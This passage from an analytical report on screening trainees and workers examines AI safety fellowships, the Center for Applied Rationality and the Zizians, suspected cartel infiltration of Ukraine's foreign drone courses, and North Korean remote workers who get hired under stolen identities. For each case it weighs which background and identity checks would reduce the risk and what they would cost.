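| References | None mentioned | Two named, contacted for some applicants | Checked at the first stage |
| Foreign applicants | ARENA pays travel and visa costs | J-1 visas for the United States, no visa support for London | Must already have, or obtain for themselves, the right to work in the US, UK or Canada |
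| Background or affiliation checks | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

None of the three gives the number of applicants in its call, so outsiders can't tell how selective they are. The programmes may still run the checks in the last row on their finalists without advertising it. LASR Labs, a similar programme in London, sets no specific requirements for experience.

MATS also runs a residency for researchers. According to a notice on Opportunity Desk, applicants give their current affiliation and work-authorisation status, but this part of the form is mostly for logistics and "is not itself assessed". MATS therefore already collects some of the information it would need to spot a conflict of interest. It also welcomes applicants whose best work is confidential. This is fair to researchers who can't publish, but some may be tempted to prove their ability by showing MATS something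 that belongs to an employer.

### What trainees can reach

Anthropic wrote that its fellows would "primarily" use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and the same interfaces that customers use. A fellow using this infrastructure has little opportunity to steal an unreleased model. The word "primarily" allows exceptions, and Anthropic did not explain in its call for applications who approves them or whether the fellows who receive them face further checks.

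MATS gives each fellow $24,000 worth of computing power, but its application page doesn't mention access to unreleased models. Fellows may still learn confidential information from their mentors. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent messages on Slack. A mentor who works at a frontier laboratory knows about unpublished results, and could reveal one while explaining why a project is unlikely to work. The laboratory has vetted the mentor but may know nothing about the fellow.

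MATS added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026 (MATS, *Autumn 2026*). It isn't publicly clear whether its fellows handle hazardous material. A project on disease surveillance might involve none, but testing whether a model can help design a pathogen could produce dangerous text without any laboratory work. MATS could determine this for each project before work starts, because it already knows the fellow's topic and mentor by then.

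### Three risks and the steps that address them

A trainee could use the skills to cause harm, pass on confidential material, or mistreat other participants. The usual selection steps do little to prevent any of these.

| Step | Using the skills to cause harm | Passing on confidential material | Mistreating other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and coding tests | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
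| Questions about motivation | Weak evidence, easy to rehearse | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| References | May reveal past misconduct | May reveal a breach at an earlier job | Useful if the programme asks about conduct |
| Work authorisation | Shows legal status, not intentions | Shows legal status, not intentions | No evidence |
| Affiliations | May reveal a link to a hostile group | May reveal a competing employer or funder | Little evidence |
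| Complaints during the programme | Useful if others notice | Useful if others notice | Often the best evidence |

Tests of technical skill may make the first risk slightly worse, because any malicious applicant who passes is also capable. ARENA looks for people who "genuinely care about AI safety", and an interviewer may notice when an applicant has given the subject no thought. But ARENA publishes its criteria, so a dishonest applicant can prepare the right answers.

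Turning away such a person would achieve little, because ARENA's course materials are open to anyone and it runs a Slack group for people who study them alone. A rejected applicant could still learn the skills, but would lose the teaching, the contacts and a line on a CV. Those can matter, particularly to somebody who wants a job at a laboratory in order to steal from it.

A programme can reduce the second risk by limiting what trainees see. Anthropic does this for models by relying on external infrastructure. Mentors could do something similar for conversations by keeping unpublished results out of any Slack channel that fellows can read. Background checks would not prevent an honest trainee from repeating a secret by accident, which can do as much damage as spying.

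The third risk depends more on how people live and work during the programme. MATS houses its fellows and serves them lunch and dinner on weekdays, so a fellow who mistreats another may share a building with them as well as an office. Mentors and staff can also mistreat trainees. A fellow needs their mentor's endorsement to get a MATS extension and may want a reference afterwards, so they have good reason not to complain.

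MATS has two private feedback forms. Only its two co-executive directors can read one, and only its board can read the other, so fellows can use the second to complain about the directors. The MATS FAQ doesn't include a code of conduct or explain how the board investigates complaints, though MATS may give fellows both when they join. ARENA's and Anthropic's calls for applications don't include a code of conduct either.

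Reference checks are more useful against mistreatment than against espionage, because mistreatment is probably much more common. Suppose that 2 of a programme's 100 finalists would seriously mistreat somebody, and that a check catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average it flags 1.6 people who would mistreat somebody and about 5 who wouldn't, so roughly a quarter of those flagged are correctly identified. In the imaginary laboratory, where threats were much rarer, fewer than 2% of the people flagged by the same check were real threats.

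Real references are probably less accurate than that, since applicants choose referees who like them. MATS already sends referees its own questions, so with little extra effort it could ask whether they know of any reason the applicant should not live and work closely with others. Calling two referees for each of 100 finalists, at 20 minutes per call, would take about 67 hours of staff time. Asking referees would miss people whose past victims never told anyone.

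### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit founded in Berkeley in 2012, shows how a training community can struggle when it relies on reputation. It taught techniques for clearer thinking at residential workshops and ran some programmes that introduced mathematicians and programmers to AI safety. Participants joined a network of alumni who met at reunions and often lived together, worked together or dated. Organisers in such a network can easily find somebody to vouch for a newcomer.

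In 2019 the centre published an account of its mistakes in dealing with a man whose former partners had accused him of abuse. No court has tested the accusations. He had attended and volunteered at the centre's events. The centre said it had left an earlier complaint to a panel of alumni volunteers and should not have relied on the panel's conclusions. It barred him after the accusations became public in 2018.

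Alumni volunteers know the community and cost nothing, but they may also know the accused, and they usually aren't trained to interview people who say they were abused. If a panel of volunteers clears someone, he can look safer than he did before anyone complained. An outside investigator would have cost the centre money and might have struggled to win people's trust, but with no friends in the group, would have found it easier to recommend excluding a popular member.

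A different group, whose members reporters call Zizians, has drawn much more attention to the centre. The name comes from Jack LaSota, who uses the name Ziz and whom authorities describe as the group's apparent leader. LaSota attended the centre's workshops, according to Wired's 2025 account of the group, but later turned against the centre. In November 2019, sheriff's deputies arrested her and three others during a protest at the centre's alumni retreat in Sonoma County, California.

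The group has since been linked to six deaths, including those of two people associated with it. The Associated Press's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes a 2022 attack on a landlord in California, his killing in 2025, the deaths of a member's parents in Pennsylvania, and a shootout in Vermont that killed a US Border Patrol agent. The table gives the latest reported stage of each case.

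| Case | Charge | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, state court: LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences | Trial postponed from February to June 2026 |
| Maryland, federal court: LaSota | Being an armed fugitive | LaSota to represent herself, November 2026 |
| Vermont: Teresa Youngblut | Murder of the border agent | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors sought the death penalty, January 2026 |
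| Vermont: Zajko | Lying to a gun dealer | No progress beyond the complaint, February 2026 |
| Pennsylvania: Zajko | Killing her parents in 2022 | Charged, June 2026 |
| California: two people | The 2022 attack on the landlord | Awaiting trial, January 2026 |
| California: another person | Killing the landlord in 2025 | Awaiting trial, February 2026 |

In February 2026, seven people with ties to the Zizians were in jail, and none of their cases had gone to trial (The Independent, *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*). Zajko claimed in court filings that police and prosecutors had lied. She was charged in June over her parents' deaths, and the prosecutor did not think she had acted alone (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). LaSota decided to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent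 self in Maryland federal prosecution*). The charges against LaSota in these reports concern guns, drugs and trespassing, and do not accuse her of killing anyone.

None of this shows that the centre's workshops caused any crime. Many people attended them without later facing criminal charges. LaSota turned against the centre about three years before the first death. It is less clear whether the people now charged with murder ever attended its events.

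A criminal record check when LaSota first attended would probably have found nothing, since her first widely reported arrest was at the 2019 protest. By then the centre was well aware of the conflict. It could bar people from its own events but could not control what they did elsewhere. Even the police had difficulty preventing violence. In Vermont, officers had been watching Youngblut and her companion for several days before the shootout, because a hotel employee had reported seeing a gun and black tactical clothing.

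A training programme should decide in advance who will investigate complaints, what that person can recommend, and whether the programme will warn others. Someone excluded from one course can apply to another. ARENA, LASR Labs and BlueDot Impact have all worked from the same building in London, so their staff may hear rumours about the same people. Rumours can protect participants, but they can also damage an innocent person's reputation at several programmes without giving that person a chance to reply. A programme could reduce this harm by sharing only the findings of its investigations and telling the person concerned what it has shared.

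### Open training and checks that rise with access

People who favour open training point first to a shortage of researchers. MATS calls reducing risks from powerful AI one of the world's most urgent and "talent-constrained" challenges, and has moved to three fellowships a year to train more people. It reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That figure suggests that the field could lose a researcher through an early rejection, though it doesn't show how many participants would have entered the field anyway.

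Formal checks would also burden some applicants more than others. A graduate of a Californian university often has a former manager who can be contacted, a credit history, and court records that an American screening firm can search in a day. An equally able programmer in Nigeria or Vietnam may have worked only for family or informal clients, and the same firm may take weeks to find anything. A programme that treats a thin record as a warning sign will turn people away for being poor or foreign.

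Work-authorisation rules already favour some applicants, for practical reasons unrelated to security. Anthropic's July terms excluded anyone who needed its help to get the right to work. MATS is more open because it can arrange J-1 visas, which the US government grants to exchange visitors after its own security checks. A foreign fellow in Berkeley may therefore have passed a government check that an American fellow did not have to take.

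The case for checks is much stronger once a trainee gains access to something non-public. A training programme could raise its checks in stages, as the security standards do for laboratory staff. ARENA could leave its course open, and a fellowship could ask about outside employers and funders before matching somebody with a mentor at a laboratory. A fellow who needed an unreleased model, or material that could help someone build a biological weapon, would go through the laboratory's own vetting for that role.

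Extensions and job offers are good times to review fellows again. About 80% of the MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, based mainly on their project and their mentor's endorsement. Over 40% of fellows in Anthropic's earlier cohorts received full-time offers, so that programme is also a way into the company. After four months, a mentor has better evidence than any interviewer of how someone behaves, including whether they respect limits on access and how they treat colleagues. But a mentor who wants to keep a productive researcher may overlook a warning sign, so somebody else should ask about conduct separately.

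Late checks can also be unfair, because a fellow may have moved countries and turned down other work before learning that a relative's job or an old debt rules them out of a sensitive project. Programmes could reduce this unfairness by publishing which projects need further vetting and by offering a different project to anyone who fails or declines it. Most fellows could finish useful research with open models, so the laboratory would need to investigate only the few who could take something it can't get back.

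## Foreign volunteers and drone training in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone schools teach foreign volunteers a skill that is much harder to learn alone than ARENA's course material, and an armed group could use it as soon as the student got home. According to press reports since 2025, Latin American criminal groups have sent members to Ukraine to learn it. No court has tested these claims, and most come from anonymous sources.

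The foreign volunteers in Ukraine's forces are paid soldiers who chose to enlist. There are about 16,000 of them, from at least 72 countries, and almost 40% come from Latin America, according to figures from the military ombudsman Olha Reshetylova published by the Ukrainian news site Babel. In The Kyiv Independent's *He fled Maduro's Venezuela. Now he leads Ukraine's South American battalion*, the analyst Viktor Kevliuk estimates the total at between 10,000 and 16,000. *Colombia's battle-hardened veterans fuel Ukraine's front lines* (Aranguren Hernández, 2026) cites Ukrainian military sources who put Colombians alone at 40%. This is consistent with the ombudsman's figure only if nearly all the Latin American volunteers are Colombian, but many Brazilians and Mexicans have also enlisted.

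### From recruiter to contract

A volunteer who enlists through the Defence Ministry goes through roughly five steps.

1. A recruiter finds the candidate. The ministry's recruitment centre for foreigners advertises in Spanish. Its website carried 72 soldiers' testimonials, 32 of them from Colombian men, when researchers counted them for EDMO's *Mass deaths and organs of foreign soldiers*. Since July 2026, approved private companies may also invite candidates.
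2. The company collects copies of identity documents, medical papers and details of any military experience. The centre must confirm that the person meets its requirements before the company arranges anything else, according to Sud.ua's *Recruitment of Foreigners to the Armed Forces of Ukraine*.
3. Ukraine pays for the journey. Lieutenant Colonel Kostiantyn Milevskyi, who heads the army department that coordinates foreigners' service, told The Kyiv Independent that it buys tickets or charters a plane from a city such as Bogotá.
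4. Officials interview the candidate, and the security services screen applicants, according to Forces News' *Foreign volunteers who fought for Ukraine being courted*. Milevskyi said recruits must also submit documents proving service in the police or contact with the army.
5. The candidate signs a contract and normally trains afterwards.

It isn't publicly clear how much of the security check happens before candidates travel to Ukraine. Refusing a candidate after they have travelled costs more, because someone has to pay for their trip home.

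### What the drone courses teach

Most of the concern is about first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using a live camera feed and usually crashes into the target. Ukrainian courses cover building drones, using them in combat, resisting electronic warfare and coordinating with other troops, according to Defense News' *Drug cartel operatives snuck into Ukraine for drone training* (2025). FPV drones take practice to fly. A spokesman for a group that tracks cartels compared it to flying a real aircraft and said that an ordinary commercial quadcopter is much easier (Altman, *Cartel Members Fought In Ukraine To Learn FPV Drone Skills*, 2025).

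None of this requires AI, though some drones in Ukraine have automatic target tracking. The pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers towards it for the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Neither Defense News nor Altman describes foreigners learning to use such software, so its part in their training is unknown. A Colombian drone operator in Ukraine said that armed groups at home still did not know how to encrypt the link between pilot and drone or fit the explosive charge as Ukrainians do. If tracking software becomes common, it will take over some of the pilot's hardest work. Armies would then have to worry less about whom they teach to fly and more about who can obtain the drones.

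### The evidence of infiltration

In July 2025 the French outlet Intelligence Online reported that Ukraine's domestic security service, the SBU, and military intelligence were jointly investigating Spanish-speaking volunteers. Mexico's intelligence service had sent the SBU a confidential memo that June, according to The Insider's *Ukraine to probe suspected infiltration of its military*. The memo reportedly warned that Mexicans had joined the International Legion, a formation for foreign fighters, to learn to fly FPV drones.

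The reports give the most detail about a suspect known as Águila-7, who registered in March 2024 with false Salvadoran papers. He posed as a humanitarian volunteer and completed a full drone course in Lviv, where his instructors grew suspicious because he already knew so much. Defense News writes that investigators later found "probable connections" to a Mexican special forces unit, some of whose former members have joined cartels. This is far from proof that a cartel sent him. Several outlets repeated the story, but they relied on Intelligence Online, and Altman wrote that his publication could not independently verify it.

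The Financial Times published its own interviews on 6 August 2026. According to Ynet's *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones* (2026), a Colombian soldier in Ukraine found that several fellow Colombians who wanted to enlist had links to criminal organisations. Taras Palianytsia, an officer at the recruitment centre, said "they were screened out and sent home".

The table lists the main claims and their grades. It mentions José David Chaparro, a Venezuelan colonel who commands a largely Colombian drone unit.

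| Claim | Who makes it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine identified Colombians with criminal links and sent them home | Palianytsia, to the Financial Times | Official statement |
| Most newly arrived South Americans lack the skills they claim | Chaparro, to The Kyiv Independent | Named witness, but not to any crime |
| Cartel recruiters want people who can learn to build and fly FPV drones | Colombian drone operator, to the Financial Times | Anonymous source |
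| Former guerrillas, paramilitaries and soldiers are learning drone warfare together | Colombian aid worker, to the Financial Times | Anonymous source |
| Mexico warned Ukraine, and Águila-7 trained under a false identity | Intelligence Online | Anonymous sources |
| At least three former Colombian guerrillas enlisted with forged papers | Intelligence Online | Anonymous source |
| A member of a Brazilian drug gang got through the screening | Forces News | Press allegation |
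| Cartel members are training with drones | Footage described by Forces News | Unverified video |

Palianytsia's statement is the best evidence, because he is a named official and the admission embarrasses his own ministry. But the published accounts don't give the number of people involved, and they disagree about when officials caught them. Focus' *Учатся управлять дронами*, a Ukrainian report in Russian, places the screening at the interview stage, while Babel writes that Ukraine suspended the suspects from service. The check worked if officials caught the suspects at an interview, but any who had already served may have gone home trained.

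Colombian armed groups have adopted drones. Ynet cites the country's Defence Ministry for 264 attacks in 2024 and 2025, which killed 15 soldiers and wounded 153. *Colombian cartels seek drone warfare expertise in Ukraine* (Gokmen, 2026) cites the same ministry for 333 strikes in 2025 alone, so either the two figures count different things or one is wrong. Neither figure shows that anyone learned to carry out such attacks in Ukraine. Most of the 264 attacks used cheap commercial drones adapted to carry or drop explosives, and guerrillas also train one another in Colombia. ZN.UA's *Drones out of the jungle* reports that the first documented attack there by a criminal group using kamikaze drones became known only in August 2026. Returning volunteers could have brought that method home, but others could have learned it from videos of the war.

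Russian and Belarusian state media have used the story. RT's *FT* (2026) relayed it the day it appeared, and Попов's *Иностранные преступные группировки превратили Украину в свою тренировочную базу* (2026) claimed in a Belarusian state newspaper that foreign criminal groups had made Ukraine their training base. An opinion column in The Blaze (2026) urged the US government to withhold aid until Ukraine expels the infiltrators, but conceded that nobody had publicly verified the claims. None of these articles is evidence that the infiltration happened. EDMO has documented Russian disinformation against Ukraine's recruitment of foreigners, much of it about Colombians, including claims that dead soldiers' organs were sold on the black market. Russia would have reason to spread the infiltration story whether or not it was true, so its use of the story doesn't show that Palianytsia's statement is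 false.

### Records that another state holds

A recruiting officer in Kyiv cannot look up a Colombian's criminal record the way an American employer can look up an American's. According to Altman, Intelligence Online reported that investigators compared the details of several suspects with files from Interpol and the US Drug Enforcement Administration. A man who carried a rifle for an armed group in a remote area but was never charged would probably not be in those files.

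A volunteer's own government may know more about him, if it is willing to share what it knows. Mexico reportedly gave its warning unprompted. Colombia's position was more awkward because President Gustavo Petro called Colombians in Ukraine "cannon fodder", urged them to come home and ratified a United Nations convention against mercenaries. A government that objects to its citizens enlisting may not want to help clear them, although it has a strong interest in identifying the dangerous ones. Petro's term ended in August 2026, and his successor has promised a harder line against armed groups.

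Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), once the country's largest rebel army, disarmed under a 2016 peace agreement, but dissident factions kept fighting. A former FARC member may have lived quietly since handing in his weapon, or he may have gone back to fighting. Ukraine would need to know which, and probably only Colombian officials or people from his home district could tell them.

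### False papers

A search for Águila-7's Salvadoran identity would not have revealed his Mexican military service, and the three former guerrillas reportedly used Panamanian and Venezuelan documents. A Mexican security company also gave two volunteers forged letters of recommendation, according to *Intelligence Report Suggests Cartel Members Enlisted in Ukraine to Learn Drone Warfare* (Socalj, 2025), a blog post that reproduces Intelligence Online's article. One of the former guerrillas appeared in internal videos from a drone training centre, and his tattoos and accent eventually exposed him.

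An interviewer could have noticed both clues before the volunteer started the course. A Spanish speaker who knows the region could ask a supposed Salvadoran about his school and neighbourhood, and might well hear from his accent that he grew up in Mexico. The interview would take perhaps an hour per applicant. An accent should only prompt more questions, because millions of Venezuelans have moved to Colombia and elsewhere, and some of their children have picked up the local accent. Fingerprints would be stronger evidence if the home country had them on file and agreed to compare them. Ukraine at least meets its volunteers in person, which open-source software projects seldom do.

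### Recruiters and donors

The July 2026 rules are meant to make private recruiters careful. Each company must deposit at least 5 million hryvnias, and the state pays 300,000 hryvnias per candidate, according to *Платеж в 5 млн гривен гарантийного взноса и 300 тыс. на кандидата*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. The minimum deposit equals the fees for about 17 candidates. A company can lose its deposit for giving false information about candidates. *На Украине утвердили новые правила приема иностранцев в ВСУ*, a Russian-language report by RTVI, adds that companies are responsible for the authenticity of the documents and must pay to send home anyone who fails the assessment or refuses to sign.

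Under these rules, a company that brings in obvious forgeries would soon lose money, but it loses nothing on a good forgery unless somebody exposes it. The recruitment centre can also end a company's contract if more than 10% of its candidates refuse to sign within a year. Infiltrators are eager to sign, so they help a company's record more than honest candidates, who may have second thoughts on arrival. The state already pays the fee in stages and could hold back the last part until the recruit had served for several months, though recruiters would probably want a higher fee for waiting.

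The conditions for joining the approved list cover sanctions, debts, bankruptcy, corruption convictions and ties to Russia. Sud.ua lists none specific to Latin American organised crime, even though Intelligence Online had alleged a year earlier that security firms in the region arranged suspects' travel. The centre has ten days to check a company, which is enough to search Ukrainian registers but may not be enough to find out who really owns a firm in Medellín.

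Many foreign volunteers never deal with an approved company. In *Kyiv plans new National Guard center to recruit foreigners*, Mukhina (2026) reports that a front-line commander complained that half of them still rely on donations to get there. A donor who buys a volunteer's plane ticket has no deposit to lose and may never have met him. The donor may also be the only person who knows how the volunteer heard about the unit, so an interviewer should ask who paid for the trip.

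### Units that choose their own soldiers

Chaparro's Bolivar Battalion has about 250 soldiers and belongs to an SBU special operations centre. He recruits differently from the rest of the army because he distrusts the recruits the central system sends. He told The Kyiv Independent that most of the South Americans now arriving are "frauds" who claim to fly drones and "deliver nothing". Milevskyi replied that recruits' documents prove their service. If Chaparro is right, the document check fails to verify even experience, which an instructor can test in an afternoon, so it can hardly be relied on to detect a hidden loyalty.

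A commander has good reason to choose volunteers carefully because he may have to fight beside them, and he sees how they behave under strain. But if he is short of pilots, he may be reluctant to ask where a gifted one learned to fly. What he learns about volunteers may also stay within the unit. One of Chaparro's soldiers transferred from another battalion. If a unit dismisses a man over a suspicion without recording it centrally, the next unit will know only that he has combat experience.

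The government plans a recruitment centre for the National Guard, which belongs to the Interior Ministry and includes some of Ukraine's most effective units. Brigade commanders had asked for help recruiting foreigners, according to *National Guard to set up recruitment centre for foreigners and stateless persons*. In September 2026, Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi announced that the centre would accompany volunteers from interviews and checks to training. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian National Guard creates recruitment center for foreign volunteers* reported his announcement and described the centre as already launched, but Mukhina still called it a plan in November.

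One office for the whole Guard could keep a single list of people its brigades have rejected. But the Defence Ministry has its own office, so an applicant refused by one could try the other unless they share their lists. Sharing names and reasons would take little effort. Both offices might then reject a volunteer because of one mistake, so he would need a way to challenge his entry on the list.

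### The pressure to fill ranks

Ukraine wants foreigners to fill 30% to 50% of its assault and infantry positions. Kevliuk estimates that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave in early 2026. Announcing the National Guard centre, Koretskyi said that "the candidate's path to service should be as fast as possible". In *Are Colombian cartels seeking to learn from Ukrainian Armed Forces' experience?*, the Ukrainian commentator Bohdan Butkevych argues that restricting the recruitment of foreigners would endanger the country more than the scandal.

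A hypothetical calculation helps to explain his concern. If 40% of 16,000 volunteers are Latin American, there are 6,400 of them. Nobody has published the share who came on behalf of a criminal group, but suppose it is 1 in 200, or 32 people. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of infiltrators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 26 infiltrators and 318 harmless soldiers. If Ukraine dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose more people than the entire Bolivar Battalion has in order to remove those 26.

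Ukraine could avoid much of this burden by saving its slowest checks for people about to start drone training. The recruitment target covers assault and infantry posts, where volunteers learn fewer skills that a cartel would pay for. Socalj writes that the SBU and military intelligence have worked together since 2023 to filter foreigners who enter FPV courses, so a rule of this kind may already exist. It has to apply to transfers as well as new arrivals. *Foreign volunteers retrain as drone operators as Ukraine’s battlefield changes* (Katola, 2026) reports that some Western volunteers who came to fight on the ground are now learning to fly FPV drones. A volunteer who was checked quickly for the infantry should face the longer check when he asks to move, just as a clearance holder does when promoted to a more sensitive post.

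### Whether a trial period screens people or teaches them first

Recruits to the Bolivar Battalion train for a couple of months before they sign a contract. The battalion covers their living costs during this time but does not pay them. Chaparro says this ensures that his soldiers are committed and able to fight. Milevskyi called the practice unusual and could not confirm it, so the only sources for it are Chaparro and one of his soldiers.

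Two months of living and training together let a commander see what documents cannot show, including whether a recruit has the experience he claimed, follows orders and gets on with others. Fellow Colombians may recognise a false story about a regiment or a home town, and a compatriot apparently made the discovery that the Financial Times reported. The lack of pay also discourages people who came only for the salary, which Milevskyi puts at two to four times what Colombians could expect at home. But it also discourages honest men with families to support, and it does not discourage an infiltrator whose group is paying him.

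The trial tests ability better than loyalty, and an infiltrator with a military background would probably do well in it. Águila-7 completed his course, but his skill raised suspicion because it didn't fit his claim to be a humanitarian volunteer. If he had said he was a former soldier, the same skill might have seemed a reason to keep him.

Another warning sign in Socalj's text is that some suspects seemed obsessed with drone lessons and neglected everything else. But an honest recruit may also keep asking to fly drones, because it seems a safer way to fight. Chaparro says that none of his soldiers has died in action in the 15 months since the battalion switched to drone warfare, while an estimated 500 Colombians have died in Ukraine since 2022.

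How well the trial protects against infiltrators depends largely on the order of the lessons. Suppose that 4 of 100 trainees are infiltrators, and that each month their colleagues expose half of those who remain. Over two months they expose 3, and 1 signs a contract. If the first month covers fitness, first aid and infantry work and the second covers drones, 2 of the infiltrators leave before any drone lessons. If drones come first, all 4 get a month of drone lessons, including the 3 who are later exposed. A recruit can also leave before signing, with whatever he has learned and no obligation to serve.

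The Kyiv Independent doesn't describe what the battalion teaches recruits before they sign the contract. Its reporter watched an infantry training session in which Chaparro also quizzed the soldiers about drones. The trial is a form of vetting if new recruits spend their unpaid months mainly on infantry work, but it is closer to a free drone course if they fly strike drones.

### Skills that go home with the volunteer

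When Ukraine dismisses a trained Colombian drone pilot and sends him home, it protects its own units but may send his skills where they could do the most harm. Ukraine would need evidence of a crime to detain him, and wanting to learn about drones is not a crime. It could at least tell the Colombian authorities whom it had sent home, what he had learned and how strong the evidence against him was. If it left out the strength of the evidence, a man dismissed over a rumour might end up on a police list.

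The larger risk may come from volunteers who were honest when they enlisted. Mexican cartels have recruited veterans of the war in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and Forces News reports that the cartels most want skilled drone pilots. Colombia retires about 10,000 service members a year, many of them in their early forties with small pensions and few prospects. A man who volunteers for the pay and serves loyally for two years may return to the same shortage of work with a more valuable skill to sell.

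Letting foreign drone pilots stay and work in Ukraine could reduce their need for a cartel's money, although many will want to go home to their families. Foreign soldiers can now qualify for veteran status on the same terms as Ukrainians, and with a residence permit this can lead to citizenship. The government has also approved a draft law that would give them more time to settle their residence status after a contract ends.

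## False identities among remote workers and open-source volunteers

A Ukrainian instructor who meets a supposed Salvadoran in person can notice that he has the wrong accent. A remote employer may see a new engineer only on a screen, and an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, may know a contributor only by username. People using false identities have won trust in both settings. North Korean workers pass hiring checks by using the identities of real Americans, and whoever was behind the username "Jia Tan" gained control of a widely used program by doing useful work on it for more than two years.

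### How North Korean workers get hired

A programmer working for the North Korean state, often from China or Russia, applies for a remote job under the name of a real American. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it running and sets it up for the programmer to control from abroad. The programmer then appears to be working from an American home. Investigators call a home that hosts such computers a laptop farm. The salary goes into an account that an accomplice controls, and much of it ends up with the North Korean government.

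Two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, pleaded guilty to helping run one of these schemes and in April 2026 were sentenced to nine years and just under eight years in prison, respectively. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, and earned North Korea over $5 million. Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers, who kept hundreds of laptops in their homes. The two men also set up shell companies to make the workers appear to work for American firms.

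The US Justice Department's latest figures, from 13 October 2026, rest partly on charges that no court has tested. The department charged 14 people over a scheme that allegedly earned more than $3 million from over 70 US companies, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud*. In September, agents also raided more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized 187 devices. The headline of Greig (2026), *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, attributes the $3 million to the raided farms, but the department did not answer when asked whether the raids and charges were connected.

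These prosecutions probably cover a small share of such schemes. The US Treasury estimated that North Korea earned nearly $800 million from them in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, which is about 100 times what the two schemes above allegedly earned over several years. Outsiders cannot check the Treasury's estimate, but the security company CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026, according to Volz in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*.

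At least one victim, a Californian defence contractor, develops AI-powered equipment. In early 2024 someone overseas used the Wang scheme to access its files and took technical data marked as subject to US arms export rules. Such rules offer little protection when a company believes it has hired an American.

No frontier laboratory is publicly known to have hired such a worker. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that few affected companies are willing to talk about it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has. OpenAI (2025) reported banning accounts whose users seemed to be running a deceptive employment scheme like North Korea's, though it could not determine their location or nationality.

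### Why the records come back clean

A criminal-record search on a stolen identity returns the record of the identity's real owner, who usually has no convictions. A second search by another firm would not help, because it would look up the same person.

Background checks may even help the fraudsters. Members of the Wang conspiracy allegedly used background-check firms to find people whose identities they wanted to steal (Lyngaas, 2026, *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*). Someone who can run the employer's check in advance can discard any identity with a conviction or a gap that might raise questions.

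KnowBe4, which trains companies to resist cyberattacks, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after a background check and four video interviews. The company also confirmed that the person on screen matched the application photograph, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). The match showed only that the face and the photograph came from the same source, so KnowBe4 needed to compare the face with something the applicant had not supplied.

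Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received five years in prison for a scheme that sold stolen American identities to North Korean workers, who used them at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. The FBI warned that some workers have also copied personal data from their employers and used it to get further jobs, in an alert described in 조's *새 직원, 알고 보니 해커"...FBI, 북한 등 '위장 취업' 경보*, a Voice of America report in Korean.

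### Tying the name to the person who does the work

In July 2025 the FBI advised employers to meet new staff in person where possible, save images of them for later comparison, and send laptops only to the address on their identity documents. North Korea has since paid more people to get round such checks. According to Greig, the FBI warned in an October 2026 notice that Americans now attend interviews, give fingerprints and take drug tests on behalf of North Korean workers.

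| Check | What it can show | How the scheme gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| US form proving the right to work | Somebody presented acceptable documents | Forged papers, or a helper who presents them |
| Video interview | Somebody with a suitable face attended | Altered video, or a stand-in on camera while the worker answers by chat |
| Call to a past employer | A person with that name worked there | The stolen name may come with a real career |
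| Laptop sent to the address on the ID | The equipment reached the stated address | An ID that gives a helper's address |
| Fingerprints or drug test | Somebody turned up | An American who gives the sample for a fee |

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the tricks in the table's first two rows. Each check helps, because it makes the fraud more expensive and the helper easier to prosecute. But a different accomplice can pass each one, and the employer may never notice that it has dealt with three people.

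Checking a person's identity, face and skills at one meeting makes it much harder to use a stand-in. For example, a laboratory could have each new remote engineer collect their laptop from an office, where a member of staff examines their passport, compares their face with images saved from the interviews, and watches them work through a technical problem for an hour. A stand-in would need the right face and a convincing passport as well as the programmer's skills. A few months later, the laboratory could invite the engineer back to explain some of their recent code, in case they had passed the laptop to somebody else.

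The laboratory should also check identity again before it replaces a lost laptop or restores a locked account. Otherwise an impostor could skip hiring and call the help desk posing as an existing employee. According to 조, the FBI began a 90-day campaign in November 2026 that urges companies to verify people at these points.

Meetings work partly because they make the fraud more expensive. The Wang scheme earned an average of about $50,000 per company, and its six American helpers received nearly $700,000 between them. A helper who could pass a technical interview could probably earn more from an honest job. But a state that wanted a frontier model's weights could afford a skilled accomplice for every meeting. It could also recruit an engineer who applies under their own name, and no identity check would catch that person.

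False alarms in identity proofing are fairly easy to resolve. Suppose a laboratory hires 500 remote staff in a year, 2 of them under false identities. If both impostors and 5% of the honest staff ask for their laptops to be sent to a different address, the laboratory would have about 27 requests to look into. It could ask all 27 people to collect their laptops in person, which would mean an extra journey for the 25 honest ones. Flags about a debt or a foreign friendship are harder to resolve, because no single meeting can settle them.

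The checks should be the same for everyone. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight* says that anti-discrimination and privacy laws still apply when employers look for fraudulent workers. Extra scrutiny of applicants who look Korean would burden many honest people and miss a worker who used an American's name and hired a stand-in who matched that identity.

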